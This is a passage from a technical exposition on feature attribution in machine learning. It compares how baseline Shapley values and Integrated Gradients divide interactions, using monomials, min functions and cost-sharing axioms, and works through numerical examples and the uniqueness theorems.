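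In a unanimity game, the output is the same whichever member of S is missing, so swapping two members changes none of the corner outputs. The symmetry axiom requires equal attributions for features that are interchangeable in this way. A method that uses only corner outputs and follows this axiom must therefore give every member of S an equal share.

But features that are interchangeable at the corners may play different roles in the model. Suppose a model calculates an insurance payout by multiplying the loss by 1 if the policy covers it and by 0 if not. For a covered loss of 10,000, with both features at 0 in the baseline, baseline Shapley gives 5,000 to each feature. Many users would say that the loss determines the amount and the coverage only determines whether it is paid. The word "not" raises a similar difficulty in text, since it modifies another word but gets an equal share of their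 interaction.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object to the equal split, using a more extreme product, x1¹⁰⁰ × x2. At (2, 2) with a zero baseline, the output is 2¹⁰¹, and baseline Shapley gives each feature half of it. Raising x1 by 1% would multiply the output by about 2.7, while raising x2 by 1% would multiply it by 1.01. They call the equal split "unsophisticated", given that we know how the function works.

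A method can divide the dividends unequally and still satisfy completeness. Dehez notes that Shapley considered this in 1953. In a weighted Shapley value, the user assigns each feature a positive weight, and the members of a set share its dividend in proportion to their weights. With weights of 4 for the loss and 1 for the coverage, the loss gets 8,000 of the payout and the coverage gets 2,000. The weights come from outside the model, so the user has to justify choosing 4 to 1 instead of, say, 10 to 1.

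For the insurance example, changing the baseline is a better remedy. If the user wants to explain the payout among covered losses, the baseline should be a loss of 0 with coverage already at 1, which attributes the full 10,000 to the loss. This works when one feature is a background condition, but the objection still applies to x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 if both features really are absent in the baseline.

### Dropping the negative interactions

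Each smoke detector could set off the alarm alone, but gets only 1/2 because the other one is there too. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) argue in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* that the Shapley value undervalues redundant features like these because it satisfies completeness.

They begin by rewriting the Shapley value. For two features i and j and a set T of other features that have already switched, the pairwise interaction is

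I_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The attribution of feature i is its main effect plus a weighted sum of its pairwise interactions with every other feature j, over every possible set T of the remaining features. If there are n features in total and T contains t of them, the weight is t! (n − 1 − t)! / n!. With two features, T can only be empty and the weight is 1/2, so the features split their interaction equally.

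A game is convex if a feature's marginal contribution never shrinks as more features switch before it. Chang and colleagues prove that this is the same as having no negative pairwise interactions. In a convex game, the Shapley value gives every group of players at least as much as the group could produce alone, so all of them have a reason to cooperate. This guarantee can fail when a game isn't convex, so Chang and colleagues propose Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), which uses the Shapley formula but replaces every negative pairwise interaction with 0. API equals the Shapley value in convex games. The min of n positive features with a zero baseline is convex, so API also gives each feature min/n.

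Their main example has eight features, each 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline:

f = max(x1, x2, x3, 4x4) + max(6x5, 6x6, 6x7, 7x8).

The Shapley value gives 13/4 to x4 and only 10/4 to x8, although x8 has the largest coefficient. This is because in the first max, x4 gets a quarter of the first unit and all of the next three, while in the second max, x8 gets a quarter of the first six units and all of the last one. API instead gives them their main effects, 4 and 7, which Chang and colleagues consider more sensible. They find the same reversal with sigmoids, S-shaped functions that level off at high values, and expect similar effects in networks that use max pooling or attention.

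They then tested API on image classifiers, dividing each picture into 400 patches. In one test, they inserted the patches from the highest attribution to the lowest until the predicted class probabilities nearly matched those for the full picture. The average number of patches needed was:

| Method | Patches needed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| API | 203 |
| KernelSHAP | 272 |
| Approximated Shapley value | 282 |
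| IG | 343 |

API needed 25% fewer patches than KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression, and 41% fewer than IG. On the classifier ResNet50, KernelSHAP sometimes did better than API in a comparison of class scores after adding the top 30% of patches or removing the bottom 30%. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because they estimate the interactions from gradients to save computation. Even with this approximation, 30 orderings took about 3 minutes per image on a high-end graphics processor, which is slower than IG.

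They also show examples from a film review classifier. In a review that says a film "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", the approximated Shapley value highlights only "hardly be", while API highlights the whole phrase. API's explanation is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the model.

### In defence of the equal split

The image results are evidence that API can rank features well, but its ranking in the eight-feature example is harder to defend. Removing x8 from the full input lowers the output by only 1, because three other features can still supply 6, while removing x4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley value ranks x4 above x8, which agrees with this test, and API ranks x8 above x4, which agrees with the test of switching on one feature alone.

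The Shapley value also does better on the insertion test here. Its ranking starts with x4 and x8, and these two features alone produce the full output of 11. API ranks x8 first, then the three features with coefficient 6, and then x4, so it takes five features to reach 11. Because API doesn't account for redundancy, it can put several features with the same information at the top of the list.

API is also not complete. Its attributions in this example add up to 32, but the output is 11, so they cannot be shares of the output. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing effects: a feature's independent effect should go entirely to that feature, an interaction should go only to the features involved, and their shares should add up to the whole interaction. The Shapley value satisfies all three, but API violates the third whenever it drops a negative interaction. The principles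 do not require equal shares, and IG satisfies them too.

For two features at (1, 1), the methods compare as follows:

| Function | Main effects | Dividend of the pair | Baseline Shapley | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0, 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Alarm | 1, 1 | −1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| XOR | 1, 1 | −2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

API distinguishes the alarm from the product, which baseline Shapley cannot do, but it gives the alarm and XOR the same attributions. A user cannot tell from (1, 1) whether the second feature is redundant or reverses the effect of the first.

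The size of API's attributions can also depend on which of two classes is being explained. Suppose the model outputs the score for "no alarm", which is 1 minus the score for "alarm". Baseline Shapley only changes the sign of each attribution, from 1/2 to −1/2. API changes each one from 1 to −1/2, because the interaction is negative for one class and positive for the other. Chang and colleagues themselves warn that removing all negative interactions could misrepresent some features in regression problems, where a decrease in the output can be as meaningful as an increase.

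## How does Integrated Gradients divide an interaction?

The Shapley value divides a dividend using only its size, whereas IG's division also depends on how the interaction grows between the baseline and the input. The simplest examples are monomials, which are products of powers such as x1ᵃ × x2ᵇ.

### Credit in proportion to the exponents

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through (tx1, tx2) as t runs from 0 to 1. The attribution of x1 is

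IG₁ = x1 × ∫₀¹ a(tx1)ᵃ⁻¹(tx2)ᵇ dt = a × x1ᵃx2ᵇ × ∫₀¹ tᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ dt = a/(a + b) × x1ᵃx2ᵇ.

The same calculation gives x2 the fraction b/(a + b), so Integrated Gradients divides the output between x1 and x2 in the ratio a : b, whatever their values. With more features, each feature's fraction is its exponent divided by the sum of all the exponents.

This is because both features grow by the same percentage at each step along the line. When each grows by 1%, x1 raises the output by about a% and x2 raises it by about b%. The ratio of their contributions is a to b at every point, so their total contributions have the same ratio.

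For x1 × x2², IG therefore gives x1 a third of the output and x2 two thirds, while baseline Shapley gives them half each. At (1, 3) the output is 9, so IG gives (3, 6) and baseline Shapley gives (4.5, 4.5). *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses x1 + x1 × x2² as a test case. Both methods attribute the added x1 term to feature x1, so at (1, 3) IG gives (4, 6) and baseline Shapley gives (5.5, 4.5). IG now ranks x2 higher, while baseline Shapley ranks x1 higher.

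Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the function x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 to argue against the equal split. IG gives x1 100/101 of the credit and x2 1/101, which they consider much fairer. This division reflects how sensitive the output is to each feature, but x2 gets less than 1% of the credit even though the output would be 0 without it.

The exponents also depend on how the user encodes the features. The volume of a cylinder is πr²h, so IG gives the radius two thirds of the volume and the height one third. If the model takes the base area instead of the radius, the volume is the base area times the height, and IG gives each half. Baseline Shapley gives half each under both encodings because the corner outputs are the same.

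### Dividing a Taylor series term by term

Many smooth functions equal their Taylor series around the baseline, which is a sum of monomials in the differences xᵢ − xᵢ'. IG splits each monomial among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. Because IG is linear, an input's attribution for the whole function is the sum of its shares of the monomials.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses Taylor series to compare attribution methods. A term that contains only one feature belongs to that feature, so the methods differ in how they divide terms that contain several. In their later paper on Taylor interactions, Deng and colleagues prove that the terms containing exactly the features in a set S add up to the dividend of S. The Shapley value divides each of these terms equally among the features in S, so it also divides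 the dividend equally. IG divides each term in proportion to the features' exponents, so its division of the dividend depends on which terms the dividend contains.

Take x1 × x2² at (1, 3) again, but with the baseline (0, 1). Writing u for x2 − 1,

x1 × x2² = x1 + 2x1u + x1u².

At the input, u is 2 and the three terms are 1, 4 and 4. The first is the main effect of x1, and the other two sum to the pair's dividend, 8. IG divides 2x1u into 2 and 2, and x1u² into 4/3 and 8/3. The attributions are (13/3, 14/3), compared with (5, 4) for baseline Shapley. The 1:2 ratio no longer holds for the interaction as a whole, because the new baseline has changed the mix of terms.

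IG can give nonzero attributions even when the terms cancel and the dividend is zero. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the function x1 × x2 − x1² × x2 is 0 at all four corners, so baseline Shapley attributes 0 to both x1 and x2. IG attributes 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 to x1 and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 to x2. On the line from the baseline to the input, the output is t² − t³, which rises to about 0.15 at t = 2/3 and then falls back to 0. Raising x2 never lowers the output on this line, but raising x1 lowers it in the second half, which is why IG gives them different attributions.

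### When the methods agree

IG and baseline Shapley agree on additive functions because these have no interaction to divide. They also agree on multilinear functions, which are linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. Every exponent in such a function is 0 or 1, so IG divides each term equally among the features it contains, as the Shapley value does. This holds for any baseline, because a multilinear function stays multilinear when its features are measured from that baseline.

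The product, the smoke alarm and the study-room score are all multilinear. XOR is also multilinear when a model computes it as x1 + x2 − 2x1 × x2. IG then gives (0, 0) at (1, 1), which hides the effect of both features, just as baseline Shapley does.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, extend the agreement to a wider class of functions. They rescale every feature so that it runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and call the rescaled features z. Suppose f is a product of k factors, h(z1) × h(z2) × … × h(zₖ), with the same differentiable function h in each. The features are interchangeable, so the Shapley value must divide the change in output equally. IG gives each feature

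∫₀¹ h′(t)h(t)ᵏ⁻¹ dt = (h(1)ᵏ − h(0)ᵏ)/k,

which is the same equal share. Because both methods are linear, they also agree on sums of such products, even if h differs from one product to the next.

This covers x1² × x2², where the exponents are equal, but not x1 × x2². Hama and colleagues point out that the interactions in this class are quite special because they don't change when their rescaled features swap places. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and there is no particular reason to expect a trained network to meet it.

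### Agreement in high dimensions

Hama and colleagues also argue that the two methods should nearly agree when there are many features. Their argument applies IG to a function built from data, not to the model itself.

It starts from cohort Shapley, which uses a table of past predictions and never runs the model on a mixture of two inputs. To explain one observation, the target, it defines v(S) as the average prediction over all observations that resemble the target on every feature in S. Computing the Shapley value of this game exactly takes time exponential in the number of features, as usual.

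IG needs a function defined between the corners, so Hama and colleagues replace the average with a weighted average. Each feature j has a variable zⱼ that runs from 0 to 1. An observation starts with a weight of 1, which is multiplied by 1 − zⱼ for every feature j on which it differs from the target. At the corners, this weighted average equals v(S). Applying IG to it takes time proportional to the number of observations times the number of features.

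The weighted average is a ratio of two multilinear functions, and a ratio is not generally multilinear. However, the target always keeps its weight of 1, while observations that differ from it on many features soon lose almost all of theirs. Once the other weights add up to less than a small number ε, the denominator is between 1 and 1 + ε, and the ratio is close to multilinear. Hama and colleagues prove that the points where this fails take up at most

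(n²/ε) × exp(−⌊ad⌋/4)

of the volume of the unit cube. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of other observations, a is the smallest fraction of the features on which any of them differs from the target, and ⌊ad⌋ is ad rounded down.

The bound depends heavily on a. With 2,000 other observations, 1,024 features and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.3% if every other observation differs from the target on at least a tenth of the features (a = 0.1). If a is only a twentieth, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

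A bound on volume also doesn't limit the difference between the attributions, because IG follows a single line through the cube. In the example with a tenth of the features, the other weights add up to less than 0.01 by the time the sliders reach 0.12, and the weighted average hardly changes after that. IG therefore assigns nearly all the credit at the start of the line, where the ratio may be far from multilinear. The theorem makes it plausible that the attributions agree, but measurements are needed to confirm it.

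Hama and colleagues compared the IG version with cohort Shapley on data from electron collisions at CERN, which have 16 features, few enough to compute cohort Shapley exactly. (With so few features, the bound is above 1.) A neural network predicted the mass of each electron pair. They scored each method by adding or removing features in order of attribution and measuring how quickly the average prediction moved. The IG version scored 9.73 for insertion and 8.84 for deletion, compared with 10.21 and 9.18 for cohort Shapley, while random rankings scored close to zero. When they explained the network's errors instead of its predictions, the IG version reached 93% and 96% of cohort Shapley's scores.

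They also compared ordinary IG with KernelSHAP on the network itself, using the same baselines for both. They scored each method by changing the model's input features directly. IG scored 18.29 for insertion and 16.32 for deletion, and KernelSHAP scored 18.54 and 16.75. These results bear more directly on how IG and baseline Shapley compare on a model, but they show only that the two rankings were about equally good. Two quite different sets of attributions can have similar scores.

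The other dataset describes molecules with 1,024 binary features, too many for exact cohort Shapley. In about half a second per molecule, the IG version scored 0.318 for insertion and a sampled estimate of cohort Shapley scored 0.052. Even with 500,000 samples, which took 75 seconds, the estimate reached only 0.149. These results strongly support using IG in practice when there are many features, but they don't show how close the IG version is to exact cohort Shapley.

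### Four functions with the same corner outputs

At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), each of the following functions has an output of 1 at the input and 0 at the other three corners:

| Function | Output at (t, 3t) | Baseline Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2 / 3 | t² | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x1 × x2² / 9 | t³ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| min(x1, x2) | t | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |
| min(2x1, x2/3) | t | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |

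The last function could describe a workshop that buys tricycle frames in boxes of two and needs three wheels for each tricycle. With 1 box and 3 wheels it can make one tricycle, and wheels are now the scarce part. On the line (t, 3t), 2x1 is 2t and x2/3 is t. The smaller term is always x2/3, so the slope with respect to x2 is 1/3 along the whole line, and IG gives x2 an attribution of 3 × 1/3 = 1.

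The two min functions have the same output at the corners and everywhere on the line. Moving one feature off the line changes their outputs differently, so their gradients differ.

Fixing the corner outputs doesn't keep IG's attributions between 0 and 1 either. The function (x1 × x2 / 3) × (1 − x1) is 0 at all four corners, and its IG attributions are (−1/6, 1/6), as in the cancelling example above. Subtracting 39 times this function from x1 × x2 / 3 leaves the corner outputs unchanged but changes the IG attributions from (1/2, 1/2) to (7, −6). Subtracting a suitable multiple of the function can give any pair of attributions that adds up to 1.

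So IG depends on the model's behaviour between the corners, which baseline Shapley does not use. This behaviour can be useful information if the intermediate inputs are realistic. For example, a workshop can have half as many frames and wheels, and it helps to know that wheels would still be in surplus. But if the features can only be 0 or 1, x1 × x2 and x1 × x2² are equal for every possible input, yet IG gives them different attributions at (1, 1). The difference comes entirely from fractional inputs that the model will never receive in use.

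Baseline Shapley, in turn, can distinguish functions that IG cannot. The functions x1 and min(x1, x2) are identical near the line (t, 3t) for t above 0, so IG gives both functions the attributions (1, 0) at the input (1, 3). Baseline Shapley gives (1, 0) for x1 and (1/2, 1/2) for min(x1, x2), because it also evaluates each function at the corner where x2 is missing, and the two functions differ there.

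### Why IG of min depends only on the final gradient

Doubling the number of frames and wheels in the bicycle workshop doubles the number of bicycles. More generally, min satisfies f(tx) = t × f(x) for every positive t, which makes it homogeneous of degree one. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by t shows that the slope at tx equals the slope at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from a zero baseline, and averaging it has no effect:

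IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

This is the gradient times the input, which takes one gradient computation, so one step was enough to compute IG exactly for min at (1, 3).

Averaging gradients helps when a feature's effect levels off before the path reaches the input, as in the one-feature example in the first section. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), averaging makes no difference because the output never levels off along the path.

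The same shortcut applies to any ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that a layer usually adds to its weighted sums. Scaling the input by t then scales the output of every layer by t, so IG with a zero baseline equals the gradient times the input. In networks with bias terms, the two generally differ.

If f(tx) = tᵏ × f(x), the slopes scale as tᵏ⁻¹ along the line, so IGᵢ is xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ divided by k. For the monomial x1ᵃx2ᵇ, k is a + b and x1 × ∂f(x)/∂x1 is a × x1ᵃx2ᵇ, so x1 receives a/(a + b) of the output, which matches the monomial rule.

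### A smoothed min

We can watch IG move towards (1, 0) by replacing min with a smoother function:

g(x1, x2) = (x1⁻ᵖ + x2⁻ᵖ)^(−1/p), with p > 0.

At p = 1, g is x1 × x2 / (x1 + x2), the formula for the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel. As p grows, g approaches min(x1, x2). For every p, g tends to 0 when either feature does, so its output, like min's, is zero at every corner except the input. Baseline Shapley therefore gives each feature half the output, whatever the value of p.

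The function g is homogeneous of degree one, so the gradient times the input gives the IG attributions. Feature i gets the share

xᵢ⁻ᵖ / (x1⁻ᵖ + x2⁻ᵖ).

At (1, 3), x1 gets 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4 of the output when p = 1 and 1/(1 + 1/9) = 9/10 when p = 2. As p grows, the rule favours the smaller feature more strongly and x1's share approaches 1, so the all-or-nothing split for min is the limiting case.

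When x1 and x2 are nearly tied, a small measurement error can reverse IG's attributions for min but barely changes them for the smoothed function. At (1, 1.01), IG gives x1 all the credit for min, but only 52% for the smoothed function with p = 10. At (1, 0.99), IG gives x2 all the credit for min, but only 53% for the smoothed function.

### From monomials to min

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the idea of a dividend from one input to all of them. If the baseline stays fixed and the input varies, the dividend of a set S becomes a function of the input, which they call a synergy function. For

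f(x1, x2) = 5 + 2x1² + sin(x2) + 4x1 × x2²

with a zero baseline, the synergy functions are 2x1² for x1, sin(x2) for x2 and 4x1 × x2² for the pair, and the constant 5 belongs to the empty set. Apart from such a constant, a nonzero synergy function of S depends on every feature in S and on no others, and it is 0 whenever any of those features has its baseline value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that every function splits into synergy functions in exactly one way.

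When x1 and x2 are zero or positive, min(x1, x2) is a synergy function of the pair, so Integrated Gradients and Sampled Shapley disagree only about how to divide one pure interaction.

Their main theorem about gradient-based methods concerns analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. By this theorem, if an attribution method is linear, and its attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials approach its attributions for the function as the degree increases, then its attributions for monomials determine its attributions for all analytic functions. The proof applies linearity to each Taylor polynomial and takes the limit. As a corollary, IG is the only method that meets these conditions and divides monomials in proportion to their exponents.

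Baseline Shapley is also linear, and its attributions also converge whenever the Taylor series converges at the corners, but it divides each monomial equally among the variables in it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that Integrated Gradients divides monomials the right way. For functions with such a series, the choice between the two methods depends on whether a variable's share of a monomial should depend on its exponent.

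The theorem doesn't apply directly to min, which has a kink wherever x1 = x2. The baseline (0, 0) lies on the kink, so min has no Taylor series there. The smoothed min above doesn't help because it isn't differentiable at (0, 0) either. It is homogeneous of degree one, and any such function that is differentiable at zero must be linear.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that softplus functions can approximate ReLUs as closely as desired. The softplus ln(1 + e^(βz))/β is analytic, and it approaches ReLU(z) as β grows. Replacing the ReLU in x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) gives an analytic approximation of min, and at (1, 3) its attributions are

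IG₁ = (ln(1 + e^(2β)) − ln 2)/(2β)

IG₂ = 3 × (1 − IG₁).

The attributions are (0.72, 0.85) for β = 1, (0.97, 0.10) for β = 10 and (0.997, 0.010) for β = 100. Their sums differ from 1 because the softplus also changes the output at the baseline, but the attributions approach (1, 0) as β grows. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports a matching result for networks with ReLU and max functions in general.

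For β = 1, the monomials lead to the same answer. The Taylor polynomials of degree 2, 4 and 6 have IG attributions of (0.75, 0.75), (0.71, 0.88) and (0.72, 0.84), which approach (0.72, 0.85). This does not work for larger β, because the Taylor series of the softplus converges only where β × |x1 − x2| is less than π. At (1, 3), it diverges once β is above about 1.57. The theorem's proof assumes that the Taylor series of an analytic function converges at every input under consideration, which is true of polynomials and exponentials but not of softplus or the sigmoid.

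The monomial rule still determines IG for any function with a continuous gradient, even where the function's Taylor series diverges. Such a function can be approximated by polynomials whose values and gradients converge to its own. IG depends only on the gradient, so the attributions for these polynomials converge to the attributions for the function. The rule therefore determines IG for every softplus approximation of min, and letting β grow then gives (1, 0) for min.

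This approach doesn't give unique attributions at a tie, because they depend on how the user smooths the kink. At (2, 2), the softplus approximation gives (1, 1) for every β. Replacing softplus with ln(1 + 3e^(βz))/β, which also approaches the ReLU as β grows, gives (1/2, 3/2) for every β, even though both approximations converge to min(x1, x2).

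## Which axioms separate the two methods?

Long before anyone applied either method to neural networks, economists studied both as rules for dividing a joint cost or profit among the people responsible for it. They compared these rules by their axioms, which are conditions, such as completeness, that a rule's answers must always meet.

### From cost shares to attributions

In a cost-sharing problem, each participant i demands an amount xᵢ, f(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands together, and the attributions are the participants' shares of that cost. Sundararajan and Najmi treat this as a special case of attribution in which the baseline is zero, no demand is negative, and raising a demand never lowers the cost. The same mathematics can divide a surplus. If one partner supplies x1 bicycle frames and another supplies x2 pairs of wheels, the attributions for min(x1, x2) divide the finished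 bicycles between them.

Shapley published his value in 1953. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, dates his suggestion for reinterpreting Shapley's axioms to 1962. The Shapley-Shubik method treats each participant's demand as a single block and averages the cost that block adds over all the orders in which the blocks can arrive. The method Aumann and Shapley introduced in 1974 sets one price for each good, equal to its average marginal cost as all demands grow from zero in fixed proportions. Each participant pays that price times the quantity demanded.

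Baseline Shapley generalises the Shapley-Shubik method, and IG generalises the Aumann-Shapley method. Both generalisations allow any baseline, as well as decreasing functions. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), IG's result of (1, 0) corresponds to a price of 1 for a frame and 0 for a pair of wheels.

### Five axioms that both methods satisfy

Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity, which earlier sections defined, and three more axioms:

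- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the attributions unchanged.

Affine scale invariance means that a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. In the workshop, counting single wheels instead of pairs changes the input to (1, 6) and the function to min(x1, x2/2), but the attributions stay the same. The axiom covers only shifting and rescaling an input. Replacing a cylinder's radius with its base area does neither, so IG can satisfy the axiom and still change its attributions.

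These axioms don't determine how to split the min between the two features. Symmetry doesn't apply at (1, 3) because the features have different values, even though swapping frames and wheels never changes the min. Measuring wheels in units of three pairs would make the input (1, 1), but the function would then be min(x1, 3x2), which isn't symmetric. Any fixed weighted average of IG and baseline Shapley also satisfies all five axioms, so every split from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) is consistent with them.

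The equal division of dividends follows from a version of the symmetry axiom that compares features only at the corners, where frames and wheels are interchangeable. This version would decide the min case in favour of baseline Shapley, but applying it means assuming that the model's behaviour between the corners is irrelevant, and the two methods differ on whether that behaviour matters.

### Demand monotonicity

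Demand monotonicity requires that if increasing a feature never lowers the output, then increasing it with everything else fixed never lowers its attribution. Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom, but IG doesn't.

With 3 pairs of wheels and a baseline of (0, 0), the credit for frames changes as follows:

| Frames (x1) | Output | Baseline Shapley, x1 | IG, x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
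| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| 3.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

With x2 fixed at 3, raising x1 from 2 to 4 increases the output from 2 to 3, but IG's credit to x1 falls from 2 to 0. The whole drop happens as x1 passes x2, when wheels (x2) become the scarce part.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that a smooth enough model can't produce such a jump. Suppose the slope with respect to feature i never exceeds M in size, and the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. Then IG's attribution to feature i changes by at most M + wL/2 times that distance, where w is the width of the feature's range. This guarantee doesn't cover networks with ReLU or max functions, because their gradients can jump.

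Smoothing the function removes the jump, but the violation remains. With x2 held at 3 in the parallel-resistor function from the previous section, x1 × x2 / (x1 + x2), IG gives x1 a credit of 0.72 at x1 = 2, 0.75 at x1 = 3 and 0.73 at x1 = 4. The credit falls to 0.25 at x1 = 30, although the output rises throughout.

Demand monotonicity also rules out IG's answer at (1, 3). At (1, 1), symmetry and completeness require 1/2 for each feature. If x2 then rises from 1 to 3, its attribution can't fall, so x2 must still get at least 1/2. The output is still 1, so x1 can get at most 1/2.

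The equal split follows from a longer list of axioms. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) considers methods that satisfy dummy and additivity, which means that the shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares for each function. It shows that, among these methods, only the random-order values satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Random-order values average over the orderings of the participants with some set of probabilities. Adding symmetry makes all orderings equally likely, which gives the Shapley-Shubik method.

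### Proportionality

Proportionality, the axiom that favours IG, requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216. The slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are equal at every point, so IG divides the output in the ratio 5:1, into 180 and 36. In baseline Shapley, x1 adds 125 if it switches first and 215 if it switches second, an average of 170. That leaves 46 for x2, more than a sixth of the output.

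Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the axiom with investors who put money into a common fund. If the return depends only on the total invested, every dollar contributes equally and should earn the same payout. Baseline Shapley breaks this rule, so an investor could gain by splitting an investment across several accounts. If the investor with 5 opens five accounts of 1 each, there are six identical accounts in the fund. Each gets 36, so the investor collects 180 instead of 170.

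Proportionality seems to concern only sums, but together with linearity and affine scale invariance it determines how to divide products too. For example,

x1 × x2² = [(x1 + x2)³ + (x1 − x2)³ − 2x1³] / 6.

At (1, 3), the first cube is 64, and proportionality divides it into 16 and 48. The second cube is −8. Affine scale invariance lets us treat −x2 as a feature with value −3, so the shares are in the ratio 1 to −3, which gives 4 and −12. The last term subtracts 2 from x1's share. The attributions are (16 + 4 − 2)/6 = 3 for x1 and (48 − 12)/6 = 6 for x2, the same as IG's. Every polynomial is a sum of powers of weighted sums like these, so the same steps give the whole monomial rule.

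Friedman and Moulin show that no additive method can satisfy dummy, demand monotonicity and proportionality (which they call average cost pricing for homogeneous goods) together. Their third method, serial cost sharing, keeps demand monotonicity but gives up scale invariance. It raises all demands at the same speed, stopping each one when it is met. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), x1 and x2 split the first 8 equally as their demands rise to (1, 1). The remaining 208 goes to x1, so the shares are 212 and 4.

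### Cutting features into steps

As the first section explained, applying the Shapley value to m equal steps of each feature gives baseline Shapley when m = 1 and approaches IG as m grows. For min at (1, 3) with m = 2, x1 moves in two steps of 0.5 and x2 in two steps of 1.5. There are six possible orders:

| Order of steps | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x1, x2, x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x1, x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
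| x1, x2, x2, x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2, x1, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x2, x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x2, x1, x1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first order, the output stays at 0 until the first step of x2 raises it to 1. In the last three orders, x2 is already at 1.5 before x1 moves, so every increase in the output comes from a step of x1. The averages are 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2.

The credit to x1 is 3/4 with m = 3, about 0.89 with m = 10 and above 0.98 with m = 100. In a long random order, both features soon complete about the same number of steps. The steps of x2 are three times as long, so x1 is almost always the smaller feature and its steps raise the output. Exceptions occur mostly near the start, when several steps of x1 may come before any step of x2. These exceptions account for less of the output as m grows, so the attributions approach (1, 0).

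The steps don't have to be equal in number. The workshop could treat each physical item as a player, with one frame and three pairs of wheels. The bicycle is complete once the frame and any pair of wheels have arrived, and the item that completes it gets the credit. The frame arrives first with probability 1/4, in which case the first pair of wheels gets the credit. Otherwise the frame gets it. The attributions are therefore 3/4 for the frame and 1/4 for the wheels. With 300 pairs of wheels, the frame would get 300/301, whereas baseline Shapley gives it 1/2 however many pairs there are.

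All of these results are Shapley values, and they differ only in what counts as a player. The Shapley axioms apply to a set of players that is already chosen, so they can't determine whether a player should be a feature, an item or a tiny increment.

### The uniqueness theorems

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG in 2017, they made two uniqueness claims about path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. The first is that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (equal attributions for networks that compute the same function). The second is that IG, which uses the straight path, is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

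Baseline Shapley satisfies all five of these axioms, but it averages over n! paths. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark after their theorem, using min at (1, 3) as the example. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) restate the first claim to include weighted averages of path methods, and note that such averages can satisfy symmetry too. The second claim is therefore a reason to prefer IG only for someone who has already decided to use a single path. A single path is simple and takes little computation, but neither advantage shows that x1 should get all the credit.

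Even among single-path methods, symmetry doesn't single out the straight line. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can use the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. This counterexample disproves the claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry, though they call it artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines.

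Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another curve, on which feature i moves as

xᵢ' + (xᵢ − xᵢ') × t^((xᵢ − xᵢ')²).

For min at (1, 3), the formula gives the path (t, 3t⁹). Along this path, x2 is smaller than x1 until t is about 0.87, so the attributions are about (0.13, 0.87). This method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry, yet it nearly reverses IG's attributions of (1, 0).

Affine scale invariance closes this gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among methods that use a single monotone path (one on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value), only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. If both features differ from their baseline values, rescaling can turn the input into (1, 1) and the baseline into (0, 0). The features then have equal values, and symmetry forces the path onto the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into IG's path, the straight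 line from the original baseline to the original input. Symmetric functions such as the product therefore determine the path for min, even though symmetry doesn't apply to min at (1, 3).

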